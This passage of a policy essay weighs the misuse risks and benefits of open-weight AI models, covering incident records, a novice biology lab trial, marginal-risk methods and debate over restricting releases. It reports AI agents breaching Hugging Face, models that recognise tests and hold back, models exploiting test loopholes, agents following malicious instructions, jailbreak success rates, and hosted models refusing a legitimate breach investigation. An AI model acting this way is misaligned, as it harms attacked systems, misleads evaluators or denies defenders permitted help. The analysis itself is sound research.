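| Grok images, winter 2025–26 | Hosted | About 3 million images (estimate) | Many victims, one common cause |
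| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Under test | One company breached | Contained, at a company many others rely on |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Under test | Four cases | One reached 15 systems through shared software |
| Meta's test incident, 2026 | Under test | One outside company altered | Single |

The harm from abuse imagery is severe and often lasts for decades. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia, whose abuse ended when she was eight. Offenders have since trained models on the pictures and offer those models for free. The systemic part of the harm is the burden on police and child protection workers. If they have to establish whether each new picture shows a real child in danger, every convincing fake takes up time they could spend helping a real child. The harm to individual victims is not systemic, because one victim's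 suffering does not cause another's and most of the cases have no shared flaw that somebody could fix.

Grok is the clearest example of widespread harm from a common cause. One service with weak guardrails harmed a very large number of people within days and published the pictures to a huge audience. People who use a downloaded model usually still have to find somewhere to post the results.

The attack on Hugging Face and the malicious Python package came closest to the shared-flaw case. Thousands of companies download models from Hugging Face and software from public package sites. An attacker who secretly altered a popular file could reach all of them through their routine updates. The agents apparently had no such aim. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the breach, using an open-weight model to analyse it after hosted models refused. These incidents should not count as systemic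 harm, but an attack by the same route could cause it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

No case in this record involves a biological attack. The available evidence is about how much models help beginners. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight Chinese model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus. Yoon told the model he wanted to start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but a person with instructions may still be unable to carry them out.

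*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some biology questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

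Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, this interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. The trial found no significant benefit, but a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting one even if AI had doubled the success rate.

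Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing that few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

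The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much laboratory skill involves movements that are easier to see than to describe. Over the weeks, participants in the AI group also came to see the models as less useful.

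Because the trial used older models, it cannot show how much the best hosted models of December 2026 would help a novice. But its results may be a fair guide to the models people can now download. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and an open-weight model has since overtaken it in general capability, though perhaps not in biology.

Nobody appears to have published a newer randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies had about ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. About nine in ten participants had little difficulty getting relevant information from the models despite their safeguards. Together with the laboratory trial, the experiment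 suggests that AI helps novices much more with planning and analysis than with practical work, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight developer Reflection AI, includes a small planning test comparing Beam with Kimi K3. The test found no material benefit from either model. Participants planned on paper and did no laboratory work, so the test cannot settle whether current open-weight models would help with that work.

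### Misuse that nobody can see

Hosts can publish the misuse they find in their records, but nobody keeps such records for private copies. The number of published cases of each kind therefore depends on how often the misuse is discovered as well as how often it happens.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse hosted models in a year and another 1,000 misuse private copies. If 5% of the hosted cases become public but only 0.5% of the private ones do, there will be 50 reports about hosted models and 5 about private copies. A reader who counted reports would conclude that hosted models were ten times as dangerous, even though misuse was equally common. Nobody knows the real rates, so the published count can't be corrected.

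A company that discovers a break-in can often tell which flaw the attacker used, but seldom which model helped to write the attack, because the attack need not leave any sign of it. CERT-UA could identify the model used in the Ukraine attack because the malicious software contacted it over the internet. A model running on the attacker's own computer would have left no such trace on the victim's machine.

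Even full records do not guarantee quick detection. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Publication can take much longer. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in September 2025 and reported it in November. Some of the test incidents it disclosed in July 2026 dated from April. The record for autumn 2026 is probably still incomplete for every kind of release.

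Abuse imagery gives the best check on this bias because the IWF searches for the images directly instead of relying on reports from AI companies. Its findings suggest that offenders mainly use open models, whereas AI companies' reports on hacking give the impression that hackers mainly use closed ones. The charity still misses much of the activity, since offenders keep models on their own devices and exchange them through encrypted channels. It expects that far more models have been trained to produce abuse imagery than it can find. No comparable body exists to collect evidence of hacking attacks and identify the models used in them.

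Careful offenders are also the hardest to count. People who know that hosts keep records have a reason to use private copies of a model, as the dark-web forums advise. Reports from hosts will therefore overrepresent careless or inexperienced users, and may make the typical misuser look less skilled than he is.

The lack of reports about private copies is weak evidence that serious misuse is rare. If 100 people had used private copies in serious attacks, and each case had a 0.5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that none became public. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against disasters, because people would notice a pandemic or the simultaneous failure of many banks whatever the attacker had used. Open-weight models have evidently not caused a disaster of that size, though they could have contributed to smaller attacks that investigators attributed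 to ordinary criminals.

That reassurance covers only a short period for the most capable downloadable models. Kimi K3, for example, has been available for about four months, since around the end of July 2026. Anthropic took about that long to disclose some of its own test incidents, even though it had the records.

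## How should the risk added by one release be measured?

A developer has to estimate the risk of a release beforehand, because much of the misuse of private copies stays hidden and nobody can recall the weights. The estimate depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. A model that finds software flaws looks dangerous next to the tools of 2023, but it may add almost no risk if people could already download a similar one last month.

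The most common approach is to compare the harm people could do with the released model to the harm they can already do without it. The difference is the marginal risk of the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the estimate into six steps, adapted from threat analysis in computer security.

### Six steps for one threat

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find flaws in other software. The first step is to identify the attackers and their resources. They could be lone hackers, small groups or states. A state agency that already employs specialists will probably gain less from a model than a beginner will.

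In the second step, the analyst describes the risk that would exist without open-weight models, and in the third, the defences that would exist without them. Attackers have long used free kits such as Metasploit and fuzzers, programs that feed a product unusual inputs until it fails. They need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.

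The analyst waits until the fourth step to look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that hosting would help much, because security staff routinely look for flaws too and a host cannot easily tell them from attackers.

The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Language models had already helped one widely used fuzzer test more of the code it examined. The sixth step is to state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

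Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without consent and reached the opposite answer, judging the marginal risk to be considerable. Open-weight image models let people with no editing skill make such pictures of a particular person, and many of the models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four of the seven, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological threats, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study, for example, had shown that language models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could already find this information online. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies did not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the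 risk, not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it, so it cannot settle whether to release the model. They also acknowledge that it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### The American government's report of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of publishing the weights of powerful models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report bases its analysis on marginal risk, as many commenters had asked. They included companies with a commercial interest in open models,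 such as Meta, but also civil society groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

NTIA's *AI Model Weights* page sets out three conditions that a risk had to meet for the agency to count it as marginal. Open-weight models had to pose more of the risk than hosted ones. They also had to pose more of it than search engines, other technology and smaller AI models. Finally, future releases had to add to the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency included this last condition because a government cannot undo earlier releases, so restrictions work best on models that nobody has published yet. NTIA added that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

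NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor a set of specific risks, choose an indicator and a threshold for each, and consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also recommended tracking the open-weight lag, which it called the "policymaking runway".

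The agency saw a weakness in its own approach. Researchers mostly study public models, so they might not find evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights until someone had released them. The agency also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

That capacity has grown slowly. By June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. All three came out weeks or months after the models were released and the technical analysis was finished. The department's testing centre has since assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

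The evidence on software flaws has changed more. Repeating the fourth step today would show that GLM-5.3 can turn published patches into working attacks. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds in part, because programmes such as Project Glasswing give some of them access to stronger models first. The verdict of February 2024 is therefore out of date, but what should replace it depends on what open-weight models are compared with. They now add a good deal to the tools of 2023. They add less to what an attacker can get from hosted models, whose safeguards also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put sophisticated attackers' success rate against such safeguards at about half when they had ten attempts. The next open-weight model may add very little to what the last one already offers.

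### A baseline that rises with every release

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two of these comparisons. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they refer to.

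Suppose one kind of attack causes $100 million of damage a year, and a developer may publish a model if it adds no more than 5% to the current figure. Ten developers, one after another, publish models that each add 4%. Every release passes, but because each 4% applies to a larger total, the yearly damage after n releases is

D(n) = $100 million × 1.04ⁿ

After ten releases it is $148 million, an increase of 48%. After eighteen it has doubled, even though every developer has kept to the rule. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn of this kind of exponential growth and describe judging each open-weight release against the developer's last one as a "slippery slope".

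Percentages also hide growth in the risk that each release adds. The first release adds $4 million and the tenth adds $5.7 million, though both are 4% increases. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want developers to state marginal risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

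The example assumes that defenders do not improve their defences. If they reduced the damage by 4% after every release, the total would hardly change. This is why the method includes the fifth step, which a developer skips if it compares its model only with other models.

Developers use baselines that move. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight when it decided to publish gpt-oss than in its earlier releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this decision rested on a "moving target" and had no external oversight. DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 also used the best existing open-weight model as a baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify a deployment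 by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

Comparison with competitors can also weaken safeguards on models already in use. If one company drops a safeguard, the others may reason that users can now get the same help elsewhere and drop theirs. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* shows why this reasoning can fail even if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Accidents, such as harm from bad health advice, become more common as more people use models without the safeguard, so every company that drops it adds to them.

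### Is it worth refusing the eleventh release?

Suppose a regulator notices the 48% rise and refuses the eleventh model. The refusal keeps the damage at $148 million a year instead of $153.9 million. That saves $5.9 million, less than 4% of the total, and the first ten models stay in circulation. If the eleventh only duplicates one of them, the refusal saves nothing, and everyone who would have used the model for legitimate work loses it. Defenders of open release can fairly say that the developer of the eleventh model is being penalized for damage attributable to the other ten.

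The argument is strong against refusing a single release but weaker against a lasting rule. If ten more releases of the same kind followed, damage would reach $219 million. Refusing all ten would avoid about a third of that, but only if the rule bound every developer able to build such models.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea itself. The author imagines a laboratory doing dangerous virus research with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Few people would accept this risk just because other laboratories were equally careless, and the author sees no reason to treat AI developers differently.

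This complaint has some support when models can substitute for one another. Suppose a criminal can try three public models, each with an independent 80% chance of giving the help he needs. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. With only two of them it would be 96%, so each model's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, and the three marginal risks add up to only 9.6 points. Each developer can correctly say that its own model makes little difference, although together the three make it almost certain that he gets help. Marginal risk measures what one developer's decision will change, but adding up these estimates does not give the risk from all the releases.

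### Three rules for deciding

A limit on marginal risk is the easiest of the three to apply because, as GovAI notes, marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. A tester can compare two models on the same tasks without knowing how many attacks happen in the world. The limit also spares developers from restrictions that would achieve nothing. Its weakness is that the baseline used for comparison rises over time.

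An absolute capability limit is a fixed threshold. For instance, a government could forbid the publication of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, even if many hosted models can already do so. CNAS argues for judging Chinese models this way. In its view, a system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens American security whether or not an American system is better. It adds that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

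That is a good argument against using the race between countries to measure danger. It is less persuasive as a complete rule for releases, because the harm a capability causes also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves. CNAS also sometimes uses relative measures itself. One of its figures is that agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, but that ratio doesn't show whether such failures are rare or constant.

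A fixed threshold also needs a good measure. Biden's order applied to models with at least tens of billions of weights, but NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests. A threshold based on size would have exempted the better model. A threshold based on capability has a different problem. After one developer releases a model above it, the rule still forbids every later model with the same ability, including those that would add no risk.

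Under a cumulative rule, the regulator fixes a reference date and limits the total increase in damage since then. If the limit is 20% above the starting $100 million, the first four releases bring the damage to $117 million, and the regulator refuses the fifth because it would bring the damage to almost $122 million. If better defences then cut the $117 million by a tenth, three more releases would fit under the limit.

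| Rule | Compared with | Models allowed out of the ten | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk of at most 5% | What is available on the day | All ten | The total can grow without limit |
| No model with a named dangerous ability | A fixed capability | Six, if the ability first appears in the seventh | Also forbids models that add nothing |
| At most 20% more damage since a fixed date | The world on that date | Four | Somebody has to measure the effect of all releases together |

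*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst could set the reference point. The researchers break an attack into parts and estimate each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate what the models add. The comparison needs more guesswork as time passes, because software, crime and defences would have changed even without AI. Some risks, such as a loss of human control over AI, have no historical frequencies to start from.

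The cumulative rule best fits the problem of many small increases, but no developer can apply it alone, since none can measure its competitors' effect on the total. It would also reward whoever publishes first. The fifth developer in the example has to stop because of damage the first four caused, and a company that expects this has a reason to release early, perhaps before it finishes testing. A regulator could reduce that pressure by reserving part of the allowance for models with unusually large benefits, though it would then have to judge those benefits.

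*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the AI industry with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge a system against criteria set in advance and a stable baseline. AI developers can use marginal risk to judge whether a particular refusal would achieve anything, but they can't use it to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

### The framework of November 2026

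The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, tried to combine these approaches for models near the frontier. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends comparing a new model with existing tools and hosted models, as Kapoor and colleagues did, but it also sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. A model that crosses one should not be released until its developer has evaluated it again.

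To place a model, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. It should assess the abilities that a well-resourced attacker could bring out by retraining the model, since these may exceed those of the released version. The threshold should therefore be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society could be unacceptable in a less prepared one. The framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so two developers could reach different answers from the same tests.

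Tse and colleagues require a developer to evaluate a model again after a material change to its training data, its post-training methods, its design, its ability to use tools and act as an agent, or how it is released. The change in release matters when a company goes from hosting a model to publishing its weights, because the filters that made the hosted version acceptable run on the company's servers and are not part of the weights.

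These triggers mostly concern changes the developer makes. A model can also become more dangerous when someone else publishes a better agent program for it, and the developer may not hear about this. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases across successive releases can compound. They ask developers to review periodically whether the trend should change the threshold for release, but they set no reference date and no limit on the total increase.

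One part of the framework reintroduces the moving baseline by setting requirements relative to the hosted frontier. Models that exceed the frontier should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those that match it should get standard tests, and those well below it need only lighter measures. An open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would have needed the standard tests in April 2026. In two years the same model may qualify for the lighter measures, although a hospital that has not updated its systems would be just as exposed to it.

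### What an average score leaves out

The framework leaves out systemic risk because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases it more than hosting the model does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. But their list of accidents includes flaws that spread from a few popular open models into many products and make them fail together, which economists would call a systemic risk.

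Ordinary capability tests would be a poor source of the missing evidence, because they give every task the same weight. Suppose a test contains 100 software flaws, each in a different product. One hundred organisations use each of 99 products, 100,000 use the other, and no organisation uses more than one. An existing model can exploit 30 of the flaws in the less widely used products, which exposes 3,000 organisations. A new model can exploit the same 30 and the flaw in the most widely used product. The score rises from 30 to 31, an increase of 3.3% that would pass a 5% limit, but the number of exposed organisations rises from 3,000 to 103,000.

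The effect of a small increase also depends on how much spare capacity the defenders have. If a repair team that can handle 500 cases a year already has 490, a 4% rise brings the total to about 510, and a backlog starts to grow. The tenth release in a series can therefore do much more damage than the first, even if both have the same score. An assessment of systemic risk would need to weight each flaw by the number of organisations that share it, and estimate how many of them could recover at once and how many products will contain the new model.

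### Small differences and models that recognise tests

Even a simple difference between two scores is harder to measure than a 5% limit suggests. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 7 points. If the score rises in proportion to the risk, a 4% increase takes it from 50% to 52%, a change far too small to detect with this test. To reduce the margin of error on the difference to 2 points, testers would need about 4,800 tasks for each model, or fewer if both models attempt the same tasks. After ten releases with 4% increases, the score would be 74%, and 100 tasks would be enough to detect the change. Testers who measure from a fixed reference date can therefore detect the total increase even when the increase from each release is too small to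 detect.

Adding tasks does not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *International report maps AI safety landscape*, Vietnam Investment Review's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Suppose a new model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but it recognises 40% of the tasks it can solve as tests and holds back on half of those, so it scores 40%. An older model that can solve only 40% and never holds back will get the same score. The testers will then report no marginal risk, although the new model can solve a quarter more tasks.

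Scores can also be too high. Tse and colleagues note that models exploit loopholes in tests, which would raise a score without any matching real-world ability. Retraining a model to do as well as it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should make it less likely to score below its ability. But outside testers can seldom do this to a competitor's hosted model, so they may compare one model's best performance with another's ordinary performance. If scores can be wrong by a quarter in either direction, a developer cannot know whether its release meets a 5% limit.

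## What is lost if powerful models are not freely released?

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk covers only the harm from a release. A model that slightly helps criminals may help hospitals, programmers and researchers much more, and they lose that help if the developer doesn't release the weights. People who favour open release also argue that withholding weights is itself dangerous because it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies.

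### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July about 25 technology companies, led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, replied with an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response because open weights also help defenders, allow outside scrutiny, increase competition and give customers more control. The letter contains no measurements of these benefits.

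By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, including Amazon, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and SpaceX. OpenAI and Google joined within days of publication, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI signed even though, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it and Anthropic as sharing a position that set them against advocates of open models.

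Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, with less capable ones exempt. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Testing should settle such questions, in his view. His colleague Guillaume Princen has been less cautious, saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

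Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* notes that Palantir is working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for American government agencies. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that customers may switch to cheaper options, including open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily meet (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). But the tests Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models, and he opposes the ban that would have protected the company most directly. OpenAI sells hosted models, so its signature seems to go against its interest, though it also publishes open-weight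 ones.

### Independent research and audit

Researchers with a model's weights can examine its internal processing, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If they can only query a hosted model, they depend on the company, which may change the model or close their account. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that auditors need the weights to find concealed faults, such as a tendency to insert hidden weaknesses into code.

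Zou and colleagues used open weights to find attack strings. Developers could then work on the weakness, but criminals could use the same method.

Auditors need the weights, but a company could let outside researchers study a model on secured computers without publishing it. The company may prefer friendly researchers, so a regulator would have to choose them or at least guarantee access. Supervised access is also likely to reach fewer people than publication, and those left out may include someone who would have found a flaw.

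Many people work with open models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. These counts include every kind of adaptation, so they give little indication of how much was safety research. Audits of open models also remain incomplete without the training data.

### Defence when hosted models refuse

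The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's security team wanted a language model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attackers had done. The team first sent the log to leading hosted models. The models' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's.

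Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent none of those credentials outside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this kind of analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team had first tried Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the team had also tried Claude Opus.

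One remedy is to give defenders hosted models with fewer restrictions, as programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak already do for selected organisations. A company that enrols before an attack could avoid the refusals, but it would still have to send its secrets to a provider, and a small company may not qualify. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

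This was one incident, described by a company that promotes open models, and nobody has published a comparison with how an unrestricted hosted model would have handled the investigation. GLM-5.2 was also months behind the best hosted models at hacking, so the case supports keeping models at its level available. It is weaker evidence on whether developers should publish the most capable ones, although defenders may need stronger models as attackers get them.

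Amodei replies that the balance between attack and defence differs by field. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years. A hospital cannot download a vaccine, so the success at Hugging Face is poor evidence about biology.

### What companies save

Revolut, a British digital bank, is the most prominent example of lower costs. In April 2026 it began running Z.ai's GLM models on its own infrastructure, and it later made them the standard coding tool for about 2,000 engineers. David Abitbol, who runs its AI infrastructure, said the cost of running models for coding fell by about 90%, to roughly $0.30 per million tokens. The bank uses 56 advanced Nvidia chips and still sends some harder tasks to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost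 of AI'*.

These are the bank's own figures, and the 90% may leave out cloud costs, specialist staff and monitoring, according to Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese*. Revolut also reported that engineers wrote code in about 60% less time, but it had lifted its limits on each engineer's AI use when it changed models and did not separate the two effects. To make the model usable, its engineers had to cut the wait before an answer began from about 14 seconds to 1.7.

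Smaller companies may save much less, because the machines cost the same whether or not anyone is using them. Suppose a company pays $150,000 a month to run its own model, and a hosted one would cost $3 per million tokens. At 500 billion tokens a month, its own model costs $0.30 per million, a saving of 90%. At 50 billion it costs $3, and the saving is gone. In a test by the Belgian research centre imec on 64 real coding tasks, a model small enough for one chip solved about a third, while a leading hosted model solved 40. The largest open-weight model matched the hosted one, but it needed an expensive machine with eight chips, according to imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*

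Companies can pay a hosting firm to run an open-weight model instead of buying hardware, and competition between hosts keeps prices low. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* gives figures from the consulting firm Capgemini for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In September 2026, open-weight models handled 72% of OpenRouter's traffic but received 27% of the spending. If traffic means tokens, a token from an open-weight model cost about 86% less than one from a hosted-only model ((27/72) ÷ (73/28) = 0.14), close to Capgemini's own average of 87%. Customers probably send easier work to the cheaper models, so the saving on the same task could be smaller.

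The shift among ordinary businesses is still modest. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp. Of Ramp's customers that buy AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that run open models in July, up from 4.5% in January.

Part of a customer's saving is profit that the developer of a hosted model would otherwise have earned and might have spent on training better models, so the saving is not all a gain to society. Developers could also create much of the same price competition without unrestricted release, by licensing their weights to several vetted hosting firms. That would not help a company like Revolut, which wants to run the model on its own machines.

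### Privacy and national independence

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines need not rely on a provider's promises about its data. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses for which open models matter. The benefit is smaller when someone else hosts the model. Many American start-ups use Chinese models through paid hosts in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. This keeps their data in the country, but they still have to trust the host.

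Governments and companies outside the United States have another reason to want model weights, which is that no foreign government or supplier can switch off a model already running on their own servers. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Access stopped for nearly three weeks, and customers who depended on those models had to stop too, according to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*.

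That independence is incomplete. A European bank that runs GLM on Nvidia chips still depends on Z.ai, a Chinese developer, for new versions of the model and on Nvidia, an American company, for new chips. It also cannot check how Z.ai trained the model. If Z.ai stopped publishing weights, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship, the bank could keep using the model it had, but that model would slowly fall behind newer ones. The bank would still have months or years to find a replacement, whereas a customer of a hosted service may lose access without notice.

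### Concentration of power

If only a few companies offer capable models, they can raise prices, decide which uses to permit, and learn a great deal about their customers' work. AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent the tools they depend on. Governments also gain power, because they can put pressure on a few companies far more easily than on thousands of people with their own copies.

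Reliance on a few hosted models is also a systemic risk in the sense used in finance, since one outage or government order can stop thousands of products at once, and their users may have no substitute. The letter's signatories warn of "a small number of single points of failure". The suspension in June was a mild example, and a company with an open-weight model ready could have continued at least its simpler tasks.

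Even with open release, many separate copies may contain the same flaw, because a few developers, most of them Chinese, produce the strongest open-weight models.

Releasing weights freely does not make models cheap to create. AI Frontiers concedes that, if progress depends on scale, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models, and they may share them only for a time. A country whose companies depend on free weights therefore relies on those firms continuing to release them, whether out of generosity or commercial strategy. Competition law and public funding for new developers could address the concentration more directly, but both work slowly, while publishing the weights gives users an alternative immediately.

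The argument that free release limits concentrated power is weakest for models that could help one person kill a great many people. Spreading a capability limits the power of the companies that would otherwise control it, but also gives the capability to people whom no court or electorate can restrain. How much concentration of power a society should tolerate to avoid this depends on how dangerous the model is.

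### Precaution, innovation and liberty

By August 2025, according to an essay in AI Frontiers, American companies were starting to routinely publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model. The essay argues that uncertain dangers should not make the gap between open and hosted models permanent. Legal rules can widen that gap even when they treat both kinds of model alike, because a developer that publishes weights cannot predict how much it might have to pay for a stranger's misuse.

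Under the essay's standard, governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Low confidence in an estimate of harm would also count against a restriction. This is a sound warning against rules based on speculation, but when confidence is low, the true risk could also be higher than the estimate. And because published weights cannot be recalled, wrongly permitting a release is harder to correct than wrongly restricting one.

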